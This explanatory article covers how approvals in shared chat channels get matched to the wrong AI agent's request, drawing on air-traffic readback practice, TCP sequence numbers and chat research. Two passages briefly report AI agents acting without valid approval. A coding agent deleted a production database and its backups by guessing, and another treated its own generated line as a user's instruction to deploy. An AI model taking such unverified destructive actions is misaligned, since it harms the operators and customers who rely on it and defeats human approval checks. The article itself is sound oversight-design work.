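# Preventing acknowledgement cross-talk in oversight channels shared by many AI agents and people

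## How a request and its acknowledgement are paired on a shared channel

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by operating other software. It can edit files, run commands or send messages without a person typing each step. Companies that use agents commonly require them to ask a person before taking a risky step, such as deleting something. In the simplest arrangement, one person answers one agent, but agents increasingly ask in group chats where several agents and several people write at once. The software company WorkOS runs more than 80 agents in Slack, a workplace chat program, according to its *Putting an agent in a shared thread makes it a colleague* (2026). Anthropic's *Turning conversation into knowledge* advises teams to put all their work in one shared channel, where people and agents can sort it together.

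A shared channel is one radio frequency, chat room or approval queue on which several parties send and receive messages. A request is a message that needs an answer before its sender may act, and it is pending until somebody answers it. An acknowledgement is a message that answers, accepts or confirms an earlier one. Acknowledgement cross-talk happens when an acknowledgement is matched to a message other than the one its author meant. Aviation researchers have studied this problem for over forty years, because many aircraft share one frequency and crews sometimes act on instructions for another flight. The term covers only honest mistakes, since deliberate forgery of approvals is a separate problem that needs its own defences.

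Suppose three agents share a chat channel with two engineers, Ruth and Daniel. The agents manage snapshots, which are copies of a database at one moment. At 14:02:10 Agent A asks for permission to delete the snapshot orders-stage-0412, which belongs to staging, the test copy of the company's system. Ruth checks that nobody needs it and starts typing a reply. At 14:02:31 Agent B asks for permission to delete orders-prod-0412, which belongs to production, the live system that customers use. One second later Ruth's reply, "yes, go ahead", appears beneath Agent B's request. Agent C posts test results, which push the requests up the screen. Daniel glances at the channel, sees a question with a yes under it and goes back to work.

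In April 2026, a coding agent on a routine staging task for PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms, deleted the production database and its backups in a single nine-second call, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reported that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data and that the agent had guessed instead of verifying. This was not cross-talk, because there was no approval for the agent to misread, but it shows how little time a person has to step in once a deletion starts.

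### Cues for matching an answer to its request

When someone approves a request on a shared channel, everyone else has to infer which request they meant from an identifier, the sender, the content of the answer, the order of the messages or their timing.

A request identifier is a label unique to one request, which the answer repeats. If Agent A's request had carried the label R-17 and Ruth had typed "R-17 yes", nobody would have had to infer which request she was answering. Chat programs offer rough equivalents. Microsoft's *Building Agents for Teams* (2026) recommends that agent developers use threads, quoted replies and emoji reactions. A quoted reply ties an answer to one earlier message, however far the conversation has since moved. WorkOS found that in a thread with two agents and four people, a mention is the only unambiguous sign of whom a message addresses. But a mention is weaker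 than a quoted reply because it doesn't identify the request, so "Agent A, yes" is clear only while Agent A has a single pending request.

People often leave out even the name of the person they are addressing. *A Large-Scale Corpus for Conversation Disentanglement* (Kummerfeld, Athreya and colleagues, 2018) describes 77,563 messages from public chat channels, each linked by hand to whatever it replied to. Nearly all came from one channel where volunteers answer technical questions. Only about 48% of the messages named a participant. The rest lack a cue that *Disentangling Online Chats with DAG-Structured LSTMs* (2021) reports is among the most useful for software that separates tangled conversations.

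Knowing who sent an acknowledgement helps match it to a request when only one person may approve. It helps very little in the snapshot channel, where both Ruth and Daniel may approve. Ilya Korovin, a developer building an approval system for chat, had to ask whether only the user who triggered a request could answer it, or anyone with access to the bot. Language models add another difficulty, because their standard interfaces have a role for "the user" but no way to tell several users apart (Bhagwat, 2026, *Building Multi-User, Multi-Channel Agents That Work Across Slack, Discord, and Telegram*). Unless the surrounding software adds names, a model receives Ruth's and Daniel's messages as if one person had written them. Models can also mistake their own messages for the user's. The blog post *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* recounts how a coding agent generated the line "Please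 deploy", treated it as the user's instruction and published a draft full of typos.

Knowing who spoke does not reveal whom they spoke to. Lobandi, Chileshe and colleagues (2026), in *BEARING*, gave a model 9,498 utterances from recorded group conversations, together with video frames and a marker for the direction of the voice. The marker raised the model's accuracy in naming the speaker from 54% to 74%. Accuracy in naming the addressee changed by only about two points, and with the transcript alone it was between 52% and 62%, depending on the recordings. Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*, found that a model with access to sound and video detected the addressee better than text-only models but worse than people did. Both tests used speech, which offers cues from tone and gaze that a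 typed "yes" lacks.

An answer can be matched to its request by content when it repeats something that only one request contains, such as "yes, delete the staging one". Ruth's message is a bare acknowledgement, an answer like "yes" or "roger" that names neither the request nor its content. Such an answer is usually harmless between one person and one agent. In an example from Mastra's *Human-in-the-Loop*, a guide by a maker of agent software, the agent offers to book the cheapest of three flights, the user types "Yes", and the agent books it. The "Yes" is clear because only one question is open, but even then Mastra recommends the method for low-risk actions. A longer answer doesn't always help, since "yes, delete the orders snapshot from 12 April" fits both snapshots.

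The remaining cues are order and timing. The simplest rule links every message to the one just before it. When Kummerfeld and colleagues applied this rule to their chat data, it produced the right link about 35% of the time, while a small neural network that combined names, timing, shared words and context reached about 72%. The 35% figure should not be applied to an approval queue with a handful of agents, because a busy help channel is a harder test, with more than three conversations under way at once over half the time. Approval software does use the rule, though. According to Mastra's product documentation, *Human-in-the-loop*, an agent that receives an approval with no identifier resumes its most recently suspended action. Applied across the snapshot channel, the same rule would assign Ruth's yes to Agent B.

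Timing gives a different result. In the chat data, about 95% of consecutive messages within a conversation came less than two minutes apart. A two-minute cutoff rules out old requests but cannot separate two that appeared 21 seconds apart. Their exact times can, because the later request appeared only one second before Ruth's reply. Nobody reads a request, considers it and types three words in one second, so she must have been answering Agent A. An agent could in principle reason this way if it knew when each message had reached her screen.

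### Air traffic radio: clearance, readback and hearback

An air traffic controller directs aircraft in a section of airspace over a shared radio frequency. Dozens of pilots may be on it at once, as Flying's *Radio Readback Could Save Your Life* notes, and each hears the controller's instructions to all the others. Only one party can usefully talk at a time, because when two transmit together, the rest miss one or both messages or hear only a buzz or squeal, according to *Pilot-Controller Communications (OGHFA BN)* (2022), an entry in the online aviation safety encyclopedia SKYbrary.

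A call sign is the name by which the controller addresses an aircraft, usually an airline name and a flight number. SKYbrary's *Call Sign Confusion* (2024) explains that many call signs are similar because airlines number their flights consecutively and schedule flights with similar numbers in the same airspace at the same time. In a training scenario from *Call Sign Confusion* by EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation, the invented flights B Jet 3158 and B Jet 3518 approach the same airport. Similarly, the snapshot names orders-stage-0412 and orders-prod-0412 are alike because a single naming scheme produced both.

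The exchange runs in a loop from controller to pilot and back. AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes* gives an example in which United 435 and Delta 435 share a frequency, and the controller wants United 435 to descend to six thousand feet. The controller gives the call sign and the clearance, which is a permission or instruction to an aircraft. The pilot repeats the altitude and the call sign, which is the readback. The controller then checks the readback against the intended clearance and corrects any mistake, which is the hearback. A controller who fails to notice or correct a wrong readback commits a hearback error, and may learn of it only when the display shows the aircraft straying from its clearance, as SKYbrary's *Read-back or Hear-back* (2024) warns.

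In the hearback, the controller checks who replied as well as what they said. *Radio and Interphone Communications*, part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's order for controllers, requires them to ensure that the items in a readback are correct and that the pilot uses a call sign. International rules require pilots to read back routes, altitudes, headings, speeds and anything that concerns entering, crossing or using a runway. SKYbrary stresses that "Roger" is not enough for these items. The word confirms that a message arrived but gives the controller nothing to compare with the original instruction.

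The last step of the loop is weak. After a correct readback, the controller often moves straight on to the next aircraft, and most crews take the lack of a correction as confirmation. But the silence is usually due to a busy frequency, so a crew cannot tell whether the controller checked the readback or never heard it.

### The same loop in an approval channel

*Human in the loop*, from the messaging infrastructure company Ably, describes the agent's version. The agent pauses and publishes a request, an authorised person reviews it and publishes a decision, and the agent verifies that person's identity and acts accordingly. The snapshot example adds a restatement and a check to Ably's sequence, and its steps correspond to the radio's as follows.

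| Step | Air traffic radio | Agent approval |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The controller sees a need, or a pilot asks | Agent A asks to delete orders-stage-0412 |
| Permission | Clearance: United 435 may descend to six thousand feet | Ruth approves |
| Restatement | Readback: the pilot repeats altitude and call sign | Agent A posts the name of the snapshot it is about to delete and the approval it relies on |
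| Check | Hearback: the controller compares this with the intended clearance | Ruth compares this with the request she meant to approve |
| Close | Correction, or silence | Correction, confirmation or silence |

The two kinds of exchange start more differently than the table suggests. Pilots make requests, but a controller can also clear an aircraft whose crew asked for nothing, so a clearance has to state what it permits. Agent exchanges usually start with the agent's request, and a human "yes" gets its meaning from whichever request the receiver attaches it to. If Delta 435 takes the clearance meant for United 435, the wrong aircraft carries out the instruction the controller gave. But if Agent B takes a yes that Ruth meant for another agent, the yes now permits a different action, and Agent B deletes a snapshot Ruth never considered.

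In Ably's sequence, the approver's software copies the identifier from the request into the answer, and the agent looks it up among its pending requests. This makes the pairing exact, as long as the person picked the right request. The agent does not restate the action before carrying it out. A restatement would give the person a second look at what is about to happen, which the identifier cannot do. If Agent B had posted "about to delete orders-prod-0412" and waited, Ruth could have stopped the deletion. Waiting matters more here than in aviation radio, because an aircraft needs time to change altitude, while a deletion may be over in seconds.

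### Four ways the pairing fails

The plainest failure is that the wrong agent takes the answer as its own, as Agent B would if it deleted the production snapshot because of Ruth's yes. SKYbrary records that on 12 April 2013 a Ryanair crew took a climb clearance meant for another Ryanair aircraft on the same frequency. The other crew did not respond, and the controller did not notice that the readback had come from the wrong aircraft. The aircraft that had wrongly taken the clearance climbed towards a third aircraft until their collision-avoidance systems ordered one crew to descend and the other to climb. Checking only the content of the readback would not have caught this error. Occasionally two parties take the same answer. At Auckland in 2007, the crews of two similar aircraft both read back a single take-off clearance, and both aircraft ended up on the runway, where they managed to stop.

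A person can also answer the wrong request. Suppose Ruth means to approve the staging request but clicks the button under the production one, which has just moved to where she was looking. The identifier doesn't protect against this, because it matches the request she clicked, and Agent B can't detect the error from the message. *Call sign confusion between two aircraft operated by the same operator*, a confidential report published by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes the radio equivalent, in which a controller gave one aircraft a descent clearance meant for another and corrected it immediately. ATSB's *Call sign confusion resulting from similar flight numbers* describes a similar case in which two flights had come onto the frequency within about five seconds of each other, and the other crew recognised the error. A shared channel lets others notice such mistakes,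 which a private one doesn't, so Daniel could catch Ruth's if he knew which request she meant to approve.

A stale acknowledgement is an answer that reaches the right agent after the request has changed, or after the sender has withdrawn or replaced it. While Ruth is checking orders-stage-0412, Agent A might edit its request to cover all seven staging snapshots from that week. Her yes would then apply to seven deletions, though she had considered only one. If the edited request keeps its old label, the answer still matches it and the mistake goes unnoticed, so a label has to belong to one exact version of a request. Mastra advises developers to tie each approval of a sensitive action to the exact details the reviewer saw, and to block the action if those details have since changed.

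Finally, a request may go unanswered without anyone noticing. If Agent B has taken Ruth's yes, Agent A is still waiting, while Ruth and Daniel both think she has dealt with its request. This is especially likely when a request is addressed to the whole channel; WorkOS observes that in a shared thread, "someone should look at this" ends up assigned to nobody. Pilots create the same uncertainty when they switch frequency without acknowledging the instruction to do so. The FAA's *Radio Communications Phraseology and Techniques*, a chapter of the US manual for pilots, points out that the controller then cannot know whether the crew received the instruction or their radio failed. A controller who hears no readback should ask again, on the assumption that another transmission may have blocked it. In the chat channel, the damage depends on how the software treats silence. An agent that waits for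 an explicit yes loses time, but one with a rule to proceed when nobody objects will delete the snapshot without approval.

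## Why the pairing fails in theory

### Messages sent more than once

Asking again after a silence can make the reply ambiguous. If Agent A repeats its request and a "yes" then arrives, Ruth may have been answering either copy. The same problem occurs in the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), a set of rules for delivering data reliably over the internet. Under TCP, the receiving computer acknowledges the packets of data that arrive, and the sender resends any packet that goes unacknowledged for too long. When an acknowledgement arrives for a packet that was sent twice, nothing in it shows which copy it answers. Karn and Partridge named this problem retransmission ambiguity in *Improving Round-Trip Time Estimates in Reliable Transport Protocols* (1987).

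The sender's timing suffers, although the data doesn't, since the copies are identical and at least one has arrived. The sender decides how long to wait before resending based on the round-trip time, the interval between sending a packet and receiving its acknowledgement. Suppose its running estimate is 1 second and it waits twice that, as the TCP specification recommended at the time. It sends a packet, resends it after 2 seconds and receives an acknowledgement 0.3 seconds later. Either the original's round trip took 2.3 seconds, or the original got lost and the copy's round trip took 0.3 seconds.

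A wrong guess makes later guesses worse. The sender updates its estimate with the formula

new estimate = α × old estimate + (1 − α) × latest measurement,

where α is typically 0.875. If it always measures from the latest copy, it records 0.3 seconds and its estimate drops to 0.91 seconds, so it will resend the next packet after about 1.8 seconds. But if the network has in fact slowed to 2.3 seconds, the sender should be waiting longer. Instead it resends sooner and sooner, and wastes capacity on copies that nobody needs. Measuring from the original has the opposite fault. Every lost packet adds the time spent waiting to the measurement, and on an unreliable link the estimate can grow without limit.

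In Karn's solution, the sender ignores the timing of any packet it sent more than once. With this rule alone, if the round trip suddenly became longer than the wait, the sender would resend every packet before its answer came back and would never get a usable measurement. So the sender also keeps the longer wait it adopted after the failed attempt until a packet gets through without being resent. Karn and Partridge reported that this method kept estimates stable on amateur packet radio, where more than half the packets were often lost. In the formal model in *Verification and Attack Synthesis for Network Protocols* (2025), the sender takes a measurement only if it sent every packet in the newly acknowledged range exactly once.

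When an agent repeats a request word for word, the ambiguity is harmless because a yes to either copy permits the same action. But if the agent changed the request before resending it, say from one snapshot to seven, it is unclear what Ruth permitted. The equivalent of Karn's rule would be to discard her yes and ask again.

### Sequence numbers and their reuse

Repeated requests can also produce more answers than the agent needs. Suppose Agent A asks to delete one snapshot, hears nothing and asks again. Ruth says yes to the original request and Daniel says yes to the repeat. Agent A acts on Ruth's answer and asks to delete a second snapshot. Daniel's yes then appears and looks like permission for the second deletion.

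A single binary digit is enough to prevent this in simple cases. In 1967 Donald Davies's team at Britain's National Physical Laboratory introduced the method now called the alternating-bit protocol. Every message carries a 0 or a 1, and its acknowledgement repeats that digit. The sender keeps resending a message until it receives the matching acknowledgement, then flips the digit for the next message. Agent A's original request and its repeat would both carry 0, and the request for the other snapshot would carry 1. Daniel's late "0 yes" wouldn't match, so Agent A would ignore it.

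The method works only if one request is open at a time and the channel delivers messages in order. A shared approval channel meets neither condition, because several requests are open at once and people answer them in any order. For example, Agent A's third request would carry 0 again, so if Daniel's "0 yes" were delayed until then, it would match a request that he had never seen.

Larger numbers postpone the problem. TCP numbers the bytes it sends using 32 binary digits, so the count restarts after about 4.3 billion values. At one gigabit per second, that takes 34 seconds. Borman, in a draft of TCP's extensions for fast networks, warns that accidental reuse can cause an especially serious kind of error, and that TCP's reliability depends on a limit on how long a packet can remain in the network. A number is safe to reuse only after every old message bearing it has disappeared. *Transmission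 Control Protocol (TCP)* (2022), the Internet Engineering Task Force's current standard, therefore requires a computer that closes a connection to wait for twice that maximum lifetime, with some exceptions. A person's reply has no maximum lifetime. Ruth may answer after lunch or the next morning, so either the request has to expire or its label must never be reused.

The same standard shows how two computers can catch an old message that neither could identify alone. In its example, a computer asks to open a connection with the number 100, but a stray request with the number 90, left over from an earlier attempt, reaches the other computer first. The receiving computer cannot tell that the request is old, so it replies as usual, giving 91 as the next number it expects. The first computer checks 91 against its own records, finds that it doesn't fit and cancels the attempt. Readback and hearback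 in air traffic radio work in the same way.

*QUIC Loss Detection* (Iyengar and Swett, 2021) describes a cleaner solution in QUIC, a newer internet protocol. QUIC never reuses a packet number within the same numbering series during a connection. It resends lost data in a new packet with a new number, so each acknowledgement refers to one particular transmission. A separate field records where the data belongs. An approval request could likewise carry a permanent label for the task and a second label that identifies the exact version Ruth saw and changes whenever the agent edits or resends the request. Text messages between controllers and aircraft carry numbers for much the same reason.

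Long labels are tiresome to type. *Sequence Number Extension for Windowed Protocols* (Touch, 2022) describes how the computers at each end of a connection can keep a longer number than the one they transmit. Similarly, Ruth could type "17" in a chat channel while the software kept the full identifier, as long as no other request she might be answering also appeared as 17.

### Grounding, and how chat separates answers from questions

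People often leave out a number that computers would repeat whenever the rules require it, and research on conversation helps explain why this usually causes no trouble. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) defines grounding as the process by which people try to reach a shared belief that the listener has understood the speaker well enough for the purpose at hand. The speaker says something, which the paper calls the presentation, and the listener then accepts it by giving some evidence of understanding. Until that happens, the listener may have understood, may have heard the words without grasping what they meant, may have noticed only that someone spoke, or may have missed the utterance.

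A bare acknowledgement can hide these differences. Ruth hadn't noticed Agent B's request, but the "yes, go ahead" under it looks like evidence that she understood it.

The pairing looks convincing because questions and answers form what researchers call adjacency pairs. After someone asks a question, people expect an answer next and interpret whatever follows accordingly. This works well in speech, where, as Clark and Brennan point out, speakers can time an acknowledgement precisely enough to show what they are acknowledging. People can't do this when typing, and an "okay" may appear in the middle of something else.

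Typing also favours "yes" over "yes, delete orders-stage-0412". Clark and Brennan argue that people in conversation try to minimise their combined effort, and that typing takes more effort than speaking. But when exact wording matters, people often accept the extra work without a rule requiring it. In British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time. Deleting a database snapshot seems to deserve at least as much care, but Ruth would have to type or copy its name.

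Requiring every confirmation to be confirmed would never end, because each confirmation is itself a message that could be misunderstood. People in conversation avoid this problem when one of them takes a next step that shows they understood. For example, a caller who has the right number thanks the operator, who then knows the caller understood. For an agent with permission to delete something, the natural next step is to delete it, so any misunderstanding is discovered too late to prevent the deletion.

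Clark and Brennan treated keyboard conversation between two people as a medium that keeps turns in sequence. In group chat, the sequence often breaks. Herring (1999), in *Interactional coherence in CMC*, surveyed research on text-only communication by computer and found many overlapping exchanges and a high degree of "disrupted adjacency", in which other messages come between a message and its reply. *Coherence and cohesion in written conversation* attributes the disruption to two features of chat: nobody can see a message until its author sends it, and there are no voice or gaze cues to regulate turns. In one example, Michael asks Ying-Lan how things are, and she replies that they are not so good. She then adds that she took a test that morning, and Michael's "What's wrong?" appears after that. She seems to have answered his question before he asked it, probably because both were typing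 at once. In another, a participant asks who Gerald Ford is before anyone in the log has mentioned him. Delays in the system had apparently put the messages in a different order from the one the participants saw.

*The interactional organization of computer mediated communication*, a study of students in a classroom chat, describes phantom adjacency pairs, in which two messages look like a question and its answer although the later one was a reply to something else. Ruth's yes and Agent B's request form such a pair. The students also misread silences, which in chat can mean that somebody is typing, has left the room or has a slow connection. These mistakes are hard to reconstruct from an ordinary log. In *Eyes of the Beholder*, Garcia and Jacobs (1999) had to film each participant's screen to find out what that person could see at a given moment. An approval log has the same weakness if it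 records when Ruth's yes arrived but not what was on her screen when she began to type.

People do learn to cope. Garley (2008) notes Herring's conclusion that chat users have many strategies to compensate for the incoherence, and O'Neill and Martin, in *Text Chat In Action*, describe how colleagues routinely keep several threads apart. Firm leadership also helps. Herring's *Pedagogical Implications of Synchronous Computer Chat* (1999) compared 1,878 messages from an online pharmacology class and a social chat group. More than three-quarters of the class's messages stayed strictly on topic, compared with half of the social group's, largely because the teacher asked most of the questions and closed each exchange. Even this class had a crossed message. The teacher asked whether there were any other problems with abbreviations, and a student answered "Oh, yeah lots." The teacher's next message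 began "If not" and moved on to the patient's medical problems. He had probably started typing before the answer appeared.

In a seminar the student can object, but an agent may have acted by then. According to preliminary work in *Discourse Coherence and Response-Guided Context Rewriting for Multi-Party Dialogue Generation* (2026), even strong language models also mix up parallel conversations, because a flat list of messages doesn't show which one replies to which.

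### The chance that another request is pending

Cross-talk between requests can occur only when an answer could fit at least two of them. How often that happens depends on how quickly requests arrive and how long they wait. If requests arrive at an average rate λ and wait an average time W, an average of λW are pending. This is Little's law, a standard result about queues, and it holds for any pattern of arrivals as long as the rate and the average wait remain stable. For example, if requests arrive at an average of one a minute and wait an average of one minute, the average number pending is one.

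To find the chance that another request is pending at the moment when someone answers one, it is necessary to assume more. Suppose that requests arrive at random and independently of each other, and that no request delays the answer to another. The chance is then

1 − exp(−λW),

where exp(−λW) is the probability that no other request is open. The table gives the result for a channel that receives one request a minute.

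| Average wait | Average number pending | Chance that another is pending |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 0.1 | 10% |
| 20 seconds | 0.33 | 28% |
| 1 minute | 1 | 63% |
| 3 minutes | 3 | 95% |

A channel with one open request on average can seem quiet, yet most answers given in it could be matched to the wrong request. Splitting it into two channels with half the traffic each would lower the chance that an answer has a possible wrong match only from 63% to 39%.

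The 63% figure depends on how requests arrive and how people handle them. If Ruth alone handles the requests, one after another, they delay each other. In the simplest model of such a queue, where the time she takes also varies at random, an average of one pending request gives a 50% chance that another request is open when she answers. Bursts raise the chance. For example, if one event sets off two agents, requests come in pairs. With a pair every two minutes, the average rate is still one request a minute, but whoever answers the first of a pair always leaves the other pending. At least half of all answers then come while another request is open, however quickly people work.

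The same formula gives the chance that a new request arrives before Ruth answers an old one. If she takes 20 seconds to read and type, and requests arrive at random, once a minute on average, this happens 28% of the time. A rule that assigns every bare yes to the newest request would misdirect those answers, assuming that Ruth always means the request she was reading and nobody else has already answered the new one. With 80 agents in the same channel, roughly the number that WorkOS runs, each asking once an hour, the figure rises to 36%.

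These percentages measure how often an error is possible, not how often one occurs, because a clear answer can still be matched to the right request.

### When two requests share a label

Labels help only if they differ. Suppose ten requests are pending and each agent picks a two-digit label at random, from 00 to 99, without checking what the others have picked. The chance that all ten differ is

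0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 × … × 0.91 = 0.63,

so at least two share a label 37% of the time. This surprises most people, who compare ten labels with a hundred possibilities. The number that counts is the number of pairs, and ten requests make 45 of them. For any particular request, the chance of sharing its label with one of the other nine is smaller, at 8.6%. Four-digit labels bring the chance of a shared label anywhere among the ten down to about 0.4%.

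That covers only pending requests. If late answers can arrive for up to an hour, the labels of closed requests matter too. At one request a minute, an hour's requests have 60 labels, and even if each label is four random digits, the chance that at least two match is about 16%.

The calculation assumes that every label is equally likely and that the agents choose independently. Real agents may collide more often. If Agent A and Agent B each number their own requests from 1, their labels are certain to collide. A single counter for the whole channel avoids this, but a two-digit counter repeats a label after 100 requests. At one request a minute, that takes an hour and 40 minutes, and a person may take longer than that to answer.

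### When expectation outweighs a garbled label

An agent that has just asked for something has good reason to expect that the next answer is meant for it. Bayes' rule shows how much a doubtful label should change that expectation. The agent multiplies its prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the label is if the answer was meant for this agent than if it wasn't.

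Suppose that nine out of ten answers that arrive soon after Agent A's requests are meant for Agent A. The odds are then 9 to 1 in its favour. Now a yes arrives with a mistyped label that is three times as likely if Ruth meant somebody else. The calculation is

9 × 1/3 = 3,

so the odds remain 3 to 1, or 75%, that the answer is for Agent A. An agent that acts on the more probable interpretation will go ahead although the label points the other way, and in a quarter of such cases it will be wrong. A crew waiting to climb is in the same position when it hears a climb clearance with a half-blocked call sign.

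The arithmetic is correct, but an agent may still be wrong to act on it, because the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. If deleting the wrong snapshot is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, an agent should act only when the odds that it is right exceed 100 to 1. Starting from 9 to 1, it would need a label that favours it by more than 11 to 1, and a garbled label that points elsewhere falls far short of that.

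This example assumes that 9 to 1 is the right starting point. If ten agents have requests pending and an answer is equally likely to be for any of them, the odds for each are 1 to 9, and an agent that cannot see the other requests will be far too confident. The rule also assumes that whoever applies it judges the evidence separately from the expectation, which people don't always do. A pilot who expects to hear a certain call sign may hear it in the noise, and so count the expectation twice.

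### Distance between identifiers and check characters

Some pairs of labels are easier to mix up than others. Hamming distance, the usual measure of how far apart two labels of the same length are, counts the positions in which they differ. The numbers 3158 and 3168 are at distance 1, so one wrong digit turns either into the other. The numbers 3158 and 3518, which belong to the two invented flights in EUROCONTROL's training scenario, are at distance 2, but a single slip can still turn one into the other, because they differ only by a swap of two neighbouring digits.

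A shared counter prevents duplicates but puts labels close together. Suppose the pending requests are numbered 4120 to 4129 and Ruth gets one digit wrong. If the error is equally likely to be in any of the four digits, it is in the last one a quarter of the time, and her answer then always matches another pending request. If the ten labels were different numbers drawn at random from all four-digit numbers, a mistyped label would match another pending request only about 0.09% of the time, and the software would reject nearly all the rest as unknown.

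A check character makes most slips detectable even when labels are close together. It is an extra character that the software calculates from the others and checks when the label comes back. Simply adding up the digits and keeping the last digit of the total would reveal any single wrong digit. It would miss swaps, because 3158 and 3518 both add up to 17. A better method multiplies each digit by its position before adding, then takes the remainder after division by 11. For 3158 this gives

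1 × 3 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 5 + 4 × 8 = 52,

which leaves a remainder of 8, so the full label is 3158-8. For 3518 the total is 48 and the remainder 4, which makes 3518-4. If Ruth swaps the digits and types 3518-8, the software finds that the check character should be 4 and rejects the label. When the remainder is 10, the label ends in X.

This scheme catches any error in one character and any swap of two different characters in a five-character label. Changing one character changes the total by its position times the change in its value. Neither number is divisible by 11, and because 11 is prime, their product isn't either, so the remainder changes. A similar argument covers swaps. Two separate errors can cancel out, and a label so garbled that its check character is effectively random has about a one in eleven chance of passing.

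Like the identifier itself, a check character doesn't protect against Ruth picking the wrong request. But if she typed "staging" next to Agent B's label, the software could compare the word with Agent B's request and detect the mismatch.

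## How often the pairing fails in recorded radio traffic

Formulas can give the chance that an answer fits two requests, but only observation can show how often people then match it to the wrong one. Air traffic control has good records of this, because control facilities tape their frequencies and researchers can compare each instruction with its reply. In the 1990s the Volpe Center, part of the US Department of Transportation, studied tapes from four kinds of controller. En route controllers direct aircraft between airports, and approach controllers direct them near airports, after departure and before landing. In the tower, local controllers handle take-offs and landings, and ground controllers direct taxiing aircraft.

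*An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) covered 47 hours of recordings from eight en route centres, in which controllers made 5,032 transmissions, including 3,576 clearances. *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) covered 48 hours (49 according to its summary) from ten towers, with 8,444 substantive messages. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) analysed 9,409 clearances in 48 hours from eight approach facilities. *An Analysis of Tower (Ground) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Volpe Center) used just over 48 hours from twelve towers. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) later studied one of the eight en route centres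 again.

In the en route, local and approach studies, about half the hours were busy and half moderately busy, and the researchers left out quiet periods such as the middle of the night. They counted a readback error when a pilot repeated something different from what the controller had said, but not when the pilot left something out. Most readback errors are not cross-talk, because the right crew answers but gets the content wrong. They still show how reliable the hearback is, which also matters for cross-talk.

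### Under one per cent, yet almost one an hour

Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998) compared the Volpe studies in *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* and found that fewer than 1% of messages led to an error. Each frequency still had close to one readback error an hour, because controllers send so many messages. In the en route, local and approach recordings together, controllers sent 21,429 substantive messages in 143 hours, or about 150 an hour. Pilots made 127 readback errors, which is 0.6% of the messages and 0.9 an hour.

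| Controllers | Hours | Messages | Readback errors | Errors per hour | Corrected | One uncorrected error every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| En route | 47 | 3,576 | 27 | 0.6 | 89% | 16 hours |
| Local (tower) | 48 | 8,444 | 19 | 0.4 | 63% | 7 hours |
| Approach | 48 | 9,409 | 81 | 1.7 | 60% | 1.5 hours |

Ground controllers corrected 50% of readback errors, which brings the average of the four rates to 66%. At one error an hour per frequency, each frequency would have an uncorrected error about every three hours. The rates vary widely, though. A facility with ten busy approach frequencies would have six or seven uncorrected errors an hour at the rate in the table, while ten en route frequencies would have one every hour and a half. The en route figure is uncertain because it is based on only three missed errors.

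In one of those three, the controller told a crew to descend to 12,000 feet, the pilot read back 2,000, and the controller went on to give the local air pressure setting. In another, the pilot got both the speed and the pressure setting wrong. The controller corrected the pressure setting, which came last, and missed the speed.

Controllers on the approach frequencies caught 11 of 14 wrong altitudes and 16 of 21 wrong radio frequencies, but only 13 of 29 wrong headings. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that controllers assign the same altitudes and frequencies repeatedly, so a wrong one stands out. A wrong heading looks much like any other heading, just as orders-prod-0412 looks like any other snapshot.

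The tower figures probably understate how often pilots misunderstood messages. Pilots talking to towers repeated all or part of 65% of messages, compared with 83% en route and 86% on approach. They answered another 27% with something like "roger", and 7% with just a click of the microphone switch. These answers cannot contain a readback error, so the count excludes any misunderstanding behind them.

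When a controller misses an error on the radio, there is often still time to correct it. A tower controller gave one departing crew a heading of 135 degrees and a take-off clearance for runway 12. The pilot read back a heading of 120, apparently mixing in the runway number. The controller missed the error but later saw the aircraft off course and corrected it.

### Stricter scoring and busier hours

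A decade later, a study for the FAA found an error rate about six times as high. *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2006) analysed 52 hours of tape recorded between October 2003 and February 2004 at five of the busiest US approach facilities. Of 11,159 pilot replies, 688 (6.2%) contained at least one error.

Much of the increase comes from the scoring. This study counted a readback as wrong if the pilot dropped a digit or left out a word such as "heading", and omissions made up 64% of the 723 errors. Under a more lenient rule, closer to the one used in the earlier studies, the rate fell to 1.3%. That is still nearly three errors an hour, but all the recordings came from busy periods.

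Controllers corrected only 58 of the 723 errors. Most of the errors they left uncorrected were omissions. They corrected just 8 of 461 omissions, presumably because a missing word rarely left any doubt. Wrong numbers allow a fairer comparison with the 1990s. Controllers corrected 38 of 128 wrong numbers, or 30%, which left 1.7 an hour uncorrected. Approach controllers in the 1996 study corrected 60%, although part of the gap may again come from the busier hours and the different scoring.

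Prinzo and colleagues point out that neither study accounted for the controller's display, which shows each aircraft's position, altitude and speed. A controller who heard a poor readback may not have corrected it because the aircraft was already doing the right thing. The correction rates therefore measure how often controllers spoke up, and controllers may have noticed some of the errors they did not correct.

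Pilots read back 83% of messages in full, up from 60% in the 1996 study, and the share of replies with both a full readback and a complete call sign rose from 37% to 61%.

### Right aircraft, wrong name

Pilots sometimes answered with a different call sign from the one the controller had just used. The Volpe researchers counted 29 such mismatches en route, 81 at the towers and 79 on approach. These made up 0.9% of messages and were more common than readback errors. More than half went uncorrected in every setting: 62% en route, 56% on the ground frequencies, 53% on approach and 52% at the towers.

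Some mismatches lasted for several exchanges. In one that Cardosi transcribed, a pilot checked in as flight 360 and the controller replied to flight 362. The pilot confirmed that 362 was right, but the controller then switched to 360 and kept using it for two more instructions, including one to change frequency. The pilot answered both as 362.

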